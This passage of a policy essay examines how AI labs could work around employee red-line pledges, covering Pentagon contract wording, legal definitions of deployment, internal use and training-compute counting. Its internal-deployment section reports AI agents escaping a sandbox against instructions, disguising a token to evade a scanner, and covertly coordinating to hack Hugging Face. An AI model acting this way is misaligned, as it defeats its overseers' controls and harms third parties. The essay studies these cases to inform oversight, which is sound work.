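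Carson did not claim that the Pentagon would argue this way, and he thought the amendment was an improvement if both sides applied it in good faith. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, also called it a significant improvement on surveillance. But he noted that it did nothing about weapons and that nobody could be sure of its effect without seeing the full contract. Other lawyers worried that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" might leave room for surveillance that the government described as incidental, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

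### Google's "should not"

Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the contract mentions both of the employees' lines. It describes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as uses that the technology is "not intended for", and adds that it "should not be used for" either. The list of the two uses ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".

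Experts told Nolan that this wording imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. "Not intended for" describes a purpose and "should not" gives advice, whereas OpenAI's amendment uses "shall not". Bullock said Google's deal lacked even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to provide. He cautioned, though, that OpenAI had published less of its contract and that other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

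The phrase about oversight is also ambiguous. It may apply only to weapons, or also to surveillance, in which case mass surveillance would be acceptable with a human supervisor. The employees' letter has the same ambiguity. Google's version also adds the word "appropriate" without specifying who decides what is appropriate. thezvi writes that Anthropic's lawyers had objected to "as appropriate" in the Pentagon's draft for Anthropic because they saw it as a loophole.

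| Wording | Does it rule out profiles built from purchased data? |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter: no permission for "domestic mass surveillance" | Yes in ordinary speech, but the term has no settled legal meaning |
| Anthropic's phrase on "analysis of bulk acquired data" | Probably yes, since it names the practice |
| OpenAI's contract as first published: "all lawful purposes" | Probably not, if buying and analysing the data are lawful |
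| OpenAI's amendment of 2 March | Yes on a plain reading, though lawyers dispute several of its terms |
| Google's contract: "should not be used for" | Not in a way the company can enforce |

None of this shows that OpenAI or Google chose its wording to evade its staff. The Pentagon wanted "lawful use" from every lab and was already asking Anthropic for it before the letter appeared. OpenAI negotiated its agreement between a Wednesday and a Friday, and haste alone would explain loose drafting. Altman also said he hoped to calm the conflict. Google had commercial and legal reasons to accept terms that its competitors had accepted and that Anthropic was being punished for refusing. According to Tom's Hardware, Google had also withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review. The withdrawal suggests that Google was not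 indifferent to the weapons line.

No one has publicly shown that the Pentagon used either company's models in the ways the employees feared. If the letter was meant to prevent those uses, the contracts made a design-around possible, but outsiders cannot tell whether one took place.

### Protection outside the contract's wording

OpenAI mainly defended itself by arguing that people were paying too much attention to the contract. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, and that this ruled out fully autonomous weapons because they need a model on the device. It kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the model's training and the filters and monitoring around it. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would stay involved, and the company could end the contract if the government broke its terms.

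Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a defence of the deal from inside OpenAI, argues that a contract matters because it records a shared understanding, and that how people carry it out matters more than how they drafted it. This is a reasonable view of a long working relationship, because a customer that wants to keep its supplier has reasons to respect an understanding that a court might not enforce.

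Amodei thought safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military work. He wrote that a model isn't told whether a human will review its answer or whether the data it receives describes Americans. In the invented example, the model would receive a table of coordinates and a request to find where each device is overnight, and an analyst tracking foreign soldiers could send the same request. Amodei runs a competitor, and Anthropic itself used filters and cleared engineers, so his argument counts against relying on safeguards alone more than against having them.

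The contract's wording may also limit the safeguards. thezvi reports that people on both sides believe a company that has agreed to "all lawful use" may not be allowed to build filters that refuse lawful requests, though he does not vouch for the legal theory. OpenAI, by contrast, claims full discretion over the safeguards, but its national security policy lead said in the week after signing that their terms "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, so it could not rely on the same defence.

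The digital-rights group EFF rejected the whole approach, arguing that secret agreements and technical assurances have never restrained surveillance agencies. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* found no meaningful restriction in the language OpenAI had shared. It also doubted that any contract could prevent misuse, and looked to Congress for rules covering every company's models. On that view, employees who fight over contract terms can at best slow the government down.

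Employees would find it harder to judge whether their company has kept to a line from its safeguards than from a contract, because most would need a security clearance to see the safeguards at work. The earlier calculation on doubt among signatories suggests that this uncertainty could easily prevent a stoppage.

### What the employees did next

Protest led OpenAI to amend the contract three days after signing it. The deal led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, and Altman apologised for it, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic". Employees were not solely responsible for the change, because customers and outside lawyers also complained, but the episode shows that a company may rewrite a disputed term quickly when its wording is public.

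Employees of rival companies, acting in a personal capacity, also signed a brief supporting Anthropic's court case against the government. More than 100 AI employees at Google asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same red lines, The Decoder reported.

When news of Google's likely deal leaked in April, close to 600 employees signed a new letter with a different red line. According to Lovely, they asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse to make the company's AI available for any classified work. That would have ruled out harmless projects along with dangerous ones, but nobody would have had to interpret "surveillance" or "oversight" to know whether Google had complied. Google signed the deal anyway. Although the new line was clearer, the employees had not said what they would do if the company crossed it.

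In 2018, thousands of signatures and several resignations helped persuade Google not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Current and former employees told Nolan that they had since lost much of that leverage. Layoffs had made people easier to replace, and one former employee said that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise. A Google DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the new deal because management had never clearly announced it.

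DeepMind's UK staff, whose union bid the first section mentioned, have come closest to attaching a consequence to their demands. They want a commitment against technology mainly intended to injure people, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google refuses, they are considering "research strikes". Staff would avoid work likely to improve Gemini significantly but continue making minor updates so that managers would not notice. Lovely cites workers who told The Guardian about the tactic, so Google knows about it, but would not necessarily know who was taking part or when a strike had begun.

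## Can a lab release a model without "deploying" it?

The sample pledge depends on the word "deploys", which the signatories have not defined. Some may take it to mean a public launch, and others the first use by anyone outside the lab. Months can pass between the two. In the meantime, a lab might offer a preview to selected customers, enrol outsiders in a tester programme, open the model to everyone under an "experimental" label, or launch it with some features switched off. In each case, managers could tell staff that the real deployment has not happened yet.

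Suppose 60 of the 200 signatories believe that "deploys" means a public launch. During a preview, the other 140 could all be certain that the lab has crossed the line and still fall short of the 150 votes needed for a stoppage. Even 51 people who hold the narrow reading are enough to prevent one. More evidence about the preview would not change their minds, because they disagree about what "deploys" means.

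In an early example, Google gave the "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro as its reason for not yet publishing a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Google released the model under that label in March 2025 and within days opened it to free users of its Gemini app. In early April, it told TechCrunch that it had already run safety tests and would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published the card in mid-April and made the model generally available in June.

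A developer that expects to revise a model soon has an ordinary reason to put off the paperwork. But the app's users could already rely on the model's answers, whatever Google called the release.

If the signatories counted every outsider's access as deployment, the lab would trigger the pledge by letting in an evaluator, who has to use the model before reporting on it. A workable definition therefore needs an exception for testing, and a lab can stretch that exception to cover customers.

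### How four laws define the moment

Legislators have faced the same difficulty. *California SB 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the law would cover any general-purpose model large enough to fall under the sample pledge.

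The law sets no minimum number of users and does not mention payment. A preview for 50 customers therefore counts as deployment unless its primary purpose is to develop or test the model. A customer that runs 200 trial questions, reports the errors and throws the answers away is testing the model. An insurer that processes its claims with the model and fills in a monthly survey is mainly using it for work, even if the lab calls both customers testers.

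The lab could reply that it gave both customers access in order to learn from them. The exception does not specify whose purpose counts, but its grammar suggests the lab's, because it ties the purpose to the act of making the model available. That reading would help a lab trying to describe a commercial preview as an evaluation. The insurer's contract would be good evidence against that description, especially if it guaranteed reliable service and required little feedback.

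The definition matters because a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A lab could comply with California's requirement by truthfully reporting that no outside evaluator was involved, but it would still trigger the sample pledge.

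The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and exception. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The governor signed the amended law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's earlier text was broader. The New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* defined deploying to include using a model oneself or making it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties". "Foreseeably" could have covered a lab that gave a model to one partner knowing that the partner would pass it on. The bill also had exceptions for development and evaluation, but they did not use the word "primary", so they gave no reason to argue about which of several purposes came first.

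By contrast, the proposed U.S. federal *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest systems to join a government evaluation programme. Any developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill defines deploying as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer".

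If the lab hands customers a copy of the model, it has clearly given up custody. But most customers instead send requests over the internet to a model on servers the lab controls, and a lawyer could argue that this model has not left the developer's custody. The argument seems weak, because the bill lists providing access separately from releasing and selling, and a definition that left out hosted services would miss one of the main ways labs sell their models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read the definition as concerning external release in general. The bill also has no exception for evaluation, so sending a copy to an outside evaluator would count as deployment.

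The EU's AI Act refers to "placing on the market" instead. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a developer first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the form of access doesn't matter, so a download, a cloud service and an API (a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to the model) all count. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists examples from the Commission's guidelines, including a chatbot on a website and a copy on a customer's own machines. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission judges each case on its facts.

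The Act's test is first supply, so a preview can meet it even if the lab saves its announcement for a later launch. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", but that exception ends when commercial supply begins. Calling a commercial preview prototyping would therefore not exempt it. A separate exception for testing in real-world conditions, which has its own safeguards, covers AI systems but does not mention the general-purpose models on which many of them run. A lab would have a better chance of avoiding placement on the EU market if it chose 50 preview customers outside the EU.

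| Law | What counts | Does a 50-customer preview count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Making the model available to a third party, unless mainly to develop or evaluate it | Yes, if customers mainly use it for their own work |
| RAISE Act, New York | The same | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, proposed | Providing access outside the developer's custody | Yes if customers receive a copy, and probably yes if they use the lab's servers |
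| AI Act, EU | First commercial supply on the EU market, paid or free | Yes, if the supply is commercial and at least one customer is in the EU |

None of these definitions requires a public launch or depends on what the lab calls the release. They do not bind the signatories, who can define "deploys" however they like, but they make the narrow reading harder to defend. A lab's own filings may also become evidence. If the lab publishes a California transparency report when a preview starts, staff can ask why it publicly reported a deployment while telling them there wasn't one. The lab might answer that it chose to publish the report early, which the law allows.

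### Two restricted releases

Testing the pledge on real releases requires assuming that each model's training used more than 10^27 FLOP and that no outside evaluator had yet reported that the model's safeguards met the lab's standard.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could use similar models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and set a price for use beyond that.

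Anthropic deployed the model on the first day if "deploys" means making it available for others to use, but not if it means a public launch. California's exception for testing would not help Anthropic much, because it covers testing of the model itself, and the participants were using the model to test their own software. Anthropic presumably learned something about Mythos from their work, but the programme's main purpose was to repair other people's code.

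The effect is harder to judge. The signatories wanted an outside check before anyone put a very capable model to work, and the participants put this one to work before such a check. But the restrictions kept it from most of the people who might have misused it, and a delay would have left some flaws open for longer. A signatory could reasonably conclude that the pledge's wording applied while wishing it did not.

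GPT-6 Astra reached the public much faster. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September 2026, two days after it named Astra its first model with critical cyber capabilities. According to its launch announcement, a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "over the coming days". The version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

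With a rollout like this, the narrow reading can excuse only a few days of use, but those days may decide the vote. If the selected organisations get access on a Monday, the evaluator reports on Thursday, and subscribers get access on Saturday, someone who counts from the public launch would find that the lab had kept to the line, while someone who counts from the first outside user would find that it had crossed the line three days before the report. Kwon and Casper describe a related problem with models inside a company, which may spread from experiments into daily work with "no single triggering moment". A staged release has dates, but the signatories have not said which one matters.

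The sample pledge still covers Astra with its cyber features held back, because the pledge concerns a model's training, not what users may ask of it. Customers with the restricted version are still using the same large model. The difficulty arises when the lab later relaxes the restrictions.

OpenAI planned to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Suppose an evaluator approves a version of a model that refuses dangerous requests, and a month later the lab removes the refusals for 30 trusted customers. The pledge requires a report before deployment, and that report already exists. Read literally, the pledge now lets the lab loosen the safeguards as far as it likes, even though the evaluator never examined the looser version.

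The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress by Representative Jay Obernolte, addresses this more directly by counting a significant change in how a developer deploys a model as a "substantial modification." Adding a feature or allowing customers to fine-tune the model qualifies if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. California already requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but it leaves each large developer to describe how it decides when a modification is substantial. A lab under the sample pledge would have even more freedom, because the pledge does not mention modifications.

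### The case for releasing in stages

A staged release can help a developer find faults while they can still do little harm. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 requests. If 50 preview customers each send 200 requests a day, the lab can expect about three such mistakes in a month, with a 95% chance of at least one. After a full launch with 100 million requests a day, it could expect about 1,000 on the first day. The preview lets the lab fix the fault after about three mistakes, provided that somebody notices them.

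A preview is much less likely to reveal rare faults. If the mistake occurs once in 10 million requests, the same month-long preview has only a 3% chance of producing it, while a full launch would produce it ten times a day. Trusted customers are also unlikely to attempt what a criminal would, so a quiet preview is poor evidence that the safeguards will hold against deliberate misuse. It cannot replace the evaluator's report.

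There are other good reasons to start with a small release. The lab can watch a few customers closely and cut them off if something goes wrong. It also gives defenders some time to prepare when a model could help both attackers and defenders, as with Mythos Preview.

These benefits create a problem for anyone drafting a pledge. If a trial with ten customers has the same consequence as a launch to ten million people, a lab that has decided to risk a stoppage has no reason to start with the trial and might skip it. The pledge would then discourage a precaution that many signatories would want.

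### Telling a trial from a release

The number of users is the easiest thing to check, provided that signatories count people, not contracts. Fifty customers with 2,000 employees each amount to 100,000 possible users, and if one customer builds the model into a popular app, the total could reach millions. But a low count is only weak reassurance, because a single customer could use the model to run or attack a power grid.

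Whether users pay is less informative, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was free to app users and the EU treats free commercial supply like a sale. The direction of payment can still help, because a lab often pays professional testers for their time, whereas a customer who pays the lab presumably wants the model's output. Credits make this harder to judge, since a customer may use the model heavily for months before receiving a bill.

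Reliance comes closest to what the signatories fear. They could ask what would stop working if the lab switched the model off tonight. The release is a trial if only test results would be lost, but the model is already doing real work if an insurer could no longer process claims. Researchers may not know how customers use the model, but a contract that promises uninterrupted service is a strong sign of reliance, and so is a customer's announcement that it has retired its old system.

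A lab can withdraw access to a model only while the model remains on servers it controls, because it cannot recall every copy once customers can download one. Even hosted access may be hard to end if large customers depend on it, so the lab should be able to name, before the trial begins, the findings that would make it stop. Withdrawal also does not undo past results, including any code the model wrote that the customer has put into use.

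A lab could easily satisfy one of these tests, for example by admitting 499 users under a cap of 500, but it would struggle to satisfy all of them and still get much commercial benefit. Two hundred people who work with old data for 30 days, pay nothing and use the lab's own servers are taking part in a trial. The Gemini release was free and Google could have withdrawn it, but it was open to far too many people to count as a trial. Astra's first few days might have counted as one if the selected organisations were only testing it, but the rollout to subscribers would not have.

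Mythos Preview falls in between. Access was limited and Anthropic could end it, but participants used the model for real work, and the model's findings could affect software that millions of people depend on. Signatories who wanted to permit a programme like this would need to explicitly exempt defensive security work and decide who may join and for how long.

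## Can a lab get the forbidden result by using the model only inside the company?

A lab can avoid the argument over previews by giving outsiders no access. Suppose it trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP and has its staff use it as a research agent before any evaluator has reported. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. For six months the model writes code, runs experiments and helps design the next model, and the lab never sells it.

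*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. It also cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Outsiders could examine GPT-4 once it was released, but they never get to examine a model that stays internal permanently.

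### What a model can do without a release

Drafters who apply a red line only at release assume that a model does harm through its customers. Kwon and Casper trace similar assumptions in AI law to product regulation, which treats development and sale as separate stages. A faulty toaster hurts few people before it is sold, but a model that does research can affect the world before release because it influences which models the lab builds next and how soon.

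Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research in 2025, argued that labs have a strong incentive to use models internally. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a lab that automates their work can turn a small lead into a larger one. It may then hold its best models back from customers to protect that lead. This was a forecast, and they acknowledged a large gap in public information about this use.

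Anthropic described this kind of internal use in its August 2026 risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised. It said its staff widely used its most capable models for research and engineering. It estimated that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company adopted, and that its research was significantly faster as a result of using the models, but less than twice as fast.

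The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites human code review, which has become the bottleneck, as one reason the gain is not larger. A simple calculation shows how a model can write most of the code without doubling the speed of research.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent writing code, and a model writes the code ten times as fast. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the team works 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the team would only double its speed.

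Models inside a lab also tend to run with fewer safeguards, usually because the users are known employees. Kwon and Casper explain that labs often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Labs may also let internal models change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Knowing the users makes deliberate misuse less likely, but it offers little protection if the model does something nobody asked for.

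OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such behaviour during limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the test's public instructions were to post on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer that should have kept it off the internet, and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

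On another occasion, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them later, so the scanner didn't detect it. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately, and then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks, but outsiders have only the company's account.

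### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did serious harm to another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was running it in an evaluation called ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than its public models have. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded.

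The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared a service for installing software and discovered they could leave one another messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

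On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face a day later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed among its main takeaways that OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing.

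The evidence is unusually detailed, but it has limits. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, though METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the text points out. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation.

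The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, not only OpenAI.

The attack happened during a test of the agents, which is a problem for anyone drafting a pledge. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from development, in which a tool is not yet operational. By that definition, OpenAI had not deployed the model even internally. Adding the words "including internal deployment" to the signatories' pledge might therefore still not have covered the most damaging known case.

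### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper examined the four laws and proposals compared in the previous section and found three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight: unclear scope, assessment only at fixed points in time, and unequal information between labs and regulators.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the word "deploy" only for third-party access, but they also cover internal use. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the authorities a confidential summary every quarter. They must also review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", though neither law defines "extensively".

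Suppose 30 of a lab's 3,000 employees use a model, but its agents run 60% of the lab's experiments. Use by 1% of employees hardly sounds extensive, even though the model does most of the experimental work. A lab that wanted to postpone the review could count users, and a lab that had let a small trial grow might never have checked whether its use had become extensive. Benzinga described Anthropic's best models as "used extensively internally", which is close to the statutory phrase, but a journalist's summary does not settle a legal definition.

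Even if both laws defined the word clearly, a lab would only have to review its own assessment, whereas the sample pledge requires it to wait for an outside evaluator. The proposed federal law is stricter on paper, requiring developers to hand over code and model files on request. But its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper find no way to enforce the handover requirement against a lab that keeps its model in-house.

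Assessment at fixed points works badly because internal models can change every day. Suppose a lab reassesses its research agent whenever a single update improves its performance by more than 10%. If weekly updates each improve it by 3%, none triggers a reassessment, but after 26 weeks the agent performs more than twice as well (1.03^26 ≈ 2.16). This can happen without the lab planning it, because engineers usually improve software in small steps and, under the laws that Kwon and Casper examined, developers largely decide for themselves which changes are big enough to matter.

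Employees differ most from regulators in their access to information, because signatories may use the model every day. A regulator cannot ask for records of a model it doesn't know about, and nobody outside the company will complain about a product they have never used. New York's registration requirement identifies the large developers, but not the models they run internally.

Signatories who work at the lab may still not know enough. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. Two hundred signatories spread across a lab might each have seen only part of the evidence. California protects whistleblowers only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who noticed something odd might not qualify.

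### Does the EU AI Act reach internal use?

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software that lets it act. The Act applies to a developer that puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A lab that gives its research agent to staff in Dublin seems to do this. Running the agent in California and sending the results to Dublin might not avoid the Act either, because it also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU.

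For models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for covering internal models, since a research agent can do little without tools and access to computers. The Commission's guidelines also list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

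A lab's lawyers could respond by citing the same recital, which excludes a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems that a developer builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The signatories could reply that the agent is helping to build the lab's next commercial model, so its work is neither purely internal nor purely scientific.

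Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly, because the Act's preamble contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. He finds a similar distinction in EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a deliberately flawed model that researchers train to study deception, but not one that improves the lab's training methods.

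Pistillo concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because some pure science is enormous, such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and EU data-protection law counts technological development as scientific research. A further exemption covers research and testing before a system enters service. On his reading, it protects building the agent but not later using it as a researcher.

Pistillo still calls the question open. Kwon and Casper also lean towards coverage, but they rely on his earlier work, so their agreement adds little independent support.

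### Six months under the sample pledge

Both sides could quote these laws in arguing over whether the lab "deploys" its research agent. The EU Act helps the signatories because it calls anyone who uses a system under their own authority a "deployer". California's law helps the lab because it refers to a decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", which sounds as if deployment and internal use are different things. The signatories could also point to industry usage, such as OpenAI's statement in July that it had "paused internal deployment" of its long-running model.

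Whether the six months defeat the line's purpose depends on what the signatories feared.

| Fear behind the line | Does six months of internal use bring it about? | Would it help to count internal use as deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Mostly not, unless somebody steals the model | A little |
| Loss of control | It could, since the agent has wide access and few safeguards | Yes, if the evaluator examines the internal version |
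| Faster AI research | Yes | Only until the evaluator reports |

If the signatories worried about criminals using the model, the lab has largely respected their purpose, because criminals have no access. But someone could still steal the model. Kwon and Casper point out that a secret research model is an especially valuable target, and that competition discourages labs from taking the time to secure it.

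For signatories who feared loss of control, internal use may be worse than a sale. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a lab unknowingly uses a model with hidden goals to automate its research, and the model gains resources and influence over its successors. Nobody has documented such a case. The Hugging Face agents were mostly trying to pass a test, but they attacked another company for days before OpenAI noticed. An evaluator's report would help only if it covered the version that staff use. If the lab's published standard deals with customers' requests, the evaluator could approve the public safeguards without examining the helpful-only model.

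Signatories who wanted to slow AI research have the clearest complaint, and the sample pledge helps them least. If the agent makes research 1.5 times as fast, the lab does nine months' work in six. Even if "deploys" included internal use, the lab could get a favourable report on its safeguards and then continue at full speed. The evaluator checks whether the model is safe to use, not how quickly it helps the lab build another.

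These differences could decide the vote. Suppose 70 of the 200 signatories mainly feared public misuse, 70 feared loss of control and 60 feared faster research. If everyone voted according to their main fear, only the last two groups, 130 people, would conclude that the lab had crossed the line, 20 fewer than the pledge requires.

A research agent could also make a stoppage less disruptive to the lab, since agents can keep working while the signatories refuse to. The bottleneck at Anthropic suggests a limit to this. If people still have to review the agents' code, unreviewed code will soon pile up once the reviewers stop work. Managers would then have to wait or adopt the code unreviewed, and adopting it might worry the signatories more than the original breach.

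### When testing becomes use

Labs have a good argument against banning all internal use, because nobody can judge a model's safeguards until someone has run it. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed failures in its long-running model, and it found them only because staff had used the model for real work. It then turned those failures into new tests. A pledge that treated every internal use as deployment would forbid some of the work that makes an evaluator's report useful. A lab may also keep a model internal simply because it costs too much to offer to customers.

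But the Hugging Face attack shows that testing can be dangerous too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. An exception for testing would therefore need conditions, such as a sandbox that outsiders have tried to break and a monitor that can stop the agents.

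It would also need an end, and trials often end gradually. Anthropic described early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 as in "provisional internal use and evaluation, with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". When an agent repairs the lab's training code, it does useful work and its developers also learn where it fails, so the lab can honestly call this either use or evaluation.

Kwon and Casper suggest asking what a system does instead of what the company calls it. They would ask whether the organisation relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These questions come close to what the signatories care about, but regulators would depend on the lab for the answers. The question about safeguards would also cover evaluations like ExploitGym, which reduce safeguards on purpose.

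Their alternative is a cap on the total computation that a model uses while running. Agent-hours can serve as a rough illustration. An evaluation with 20,000 agents running for ten hours each uses 200,000 agent-hours. A research deployment of 5,000 agents running day and night uses about 22 million in six months. A cap of 400,000 would allow two such evaluations but stop the research deployment after 80 hours.

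Agent-hours are easier to check than reliance because the lab's machines already record them, but they are a poor measure of danger. Seven hundred agents attacking another company for three days would use only about 50,000 agent-hours, well under the cap.

What staff do with the agent's code is a better sign of when the trial has ended. In a test, they study the code and can then throw it away. Once they merge it into the software that trains the next model, the lab is using the agent to build its successor, even if staff are still learning from the agent's mistakes. Software teams normally log the date of each merge, so signatories could check that record instead of relying on anyone's description of the project.

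## Can a training run be split, shrunk or renamed to stay under a line?

Records of merged code can show when a lab began to rely on a model, but the sample pledge covers the model only if its training took more than 10^27 FLOP. A lab could stay below that by splitting the training into parts, getting the same abilities from less training, or treating further training as a new project with a new name. Signatories need to know how to count training FLOP before they can tell whether a lab has done this.

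### Counting the operations

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and store what they learn in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A widely used estimate of the computation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When the model predicts a token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

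Suppose a lab trains a model with 3 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (3 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.9 × 10^27, just under the line. The lab then uses another 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP on post-training. Most of this is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Each stage is under the line on its own, but together they total 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, which is over it.

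Most signatories would probably add the two stages together, but the pledge doesn't require it. Different teams may have run the stages months apart, with separate budgets, and a manager could sincerely think of the first one as "the training run". Post-training on this scale is realistic. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training, the large first stage.

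The computation used in RL is easy to undercount, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning takes 6. If the model writes four attempts for each one it learns from, writing takes 8 operations for every 6 used in learning. A lab that reports only the learning therefore leaves out more than half of the RL computation. With a first run of 0.5 × 10^27 operations and RL of 0.9 × 10^27, the true total would be 1.4 × 10^27, but the lab would report about 0.89 × 10^27.

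The formula can also give a wrong result if people use the wrong number of parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas multiplying by all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk falls between the two figures.

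A looped transformer creates the opposite problem because it uses the same parameters several times per token. For a looped model with 1.5 trillion parameters trained on 60 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^26. If the model runs every layer twice, the real figure is 1.08 × 10^27, which is over the line.

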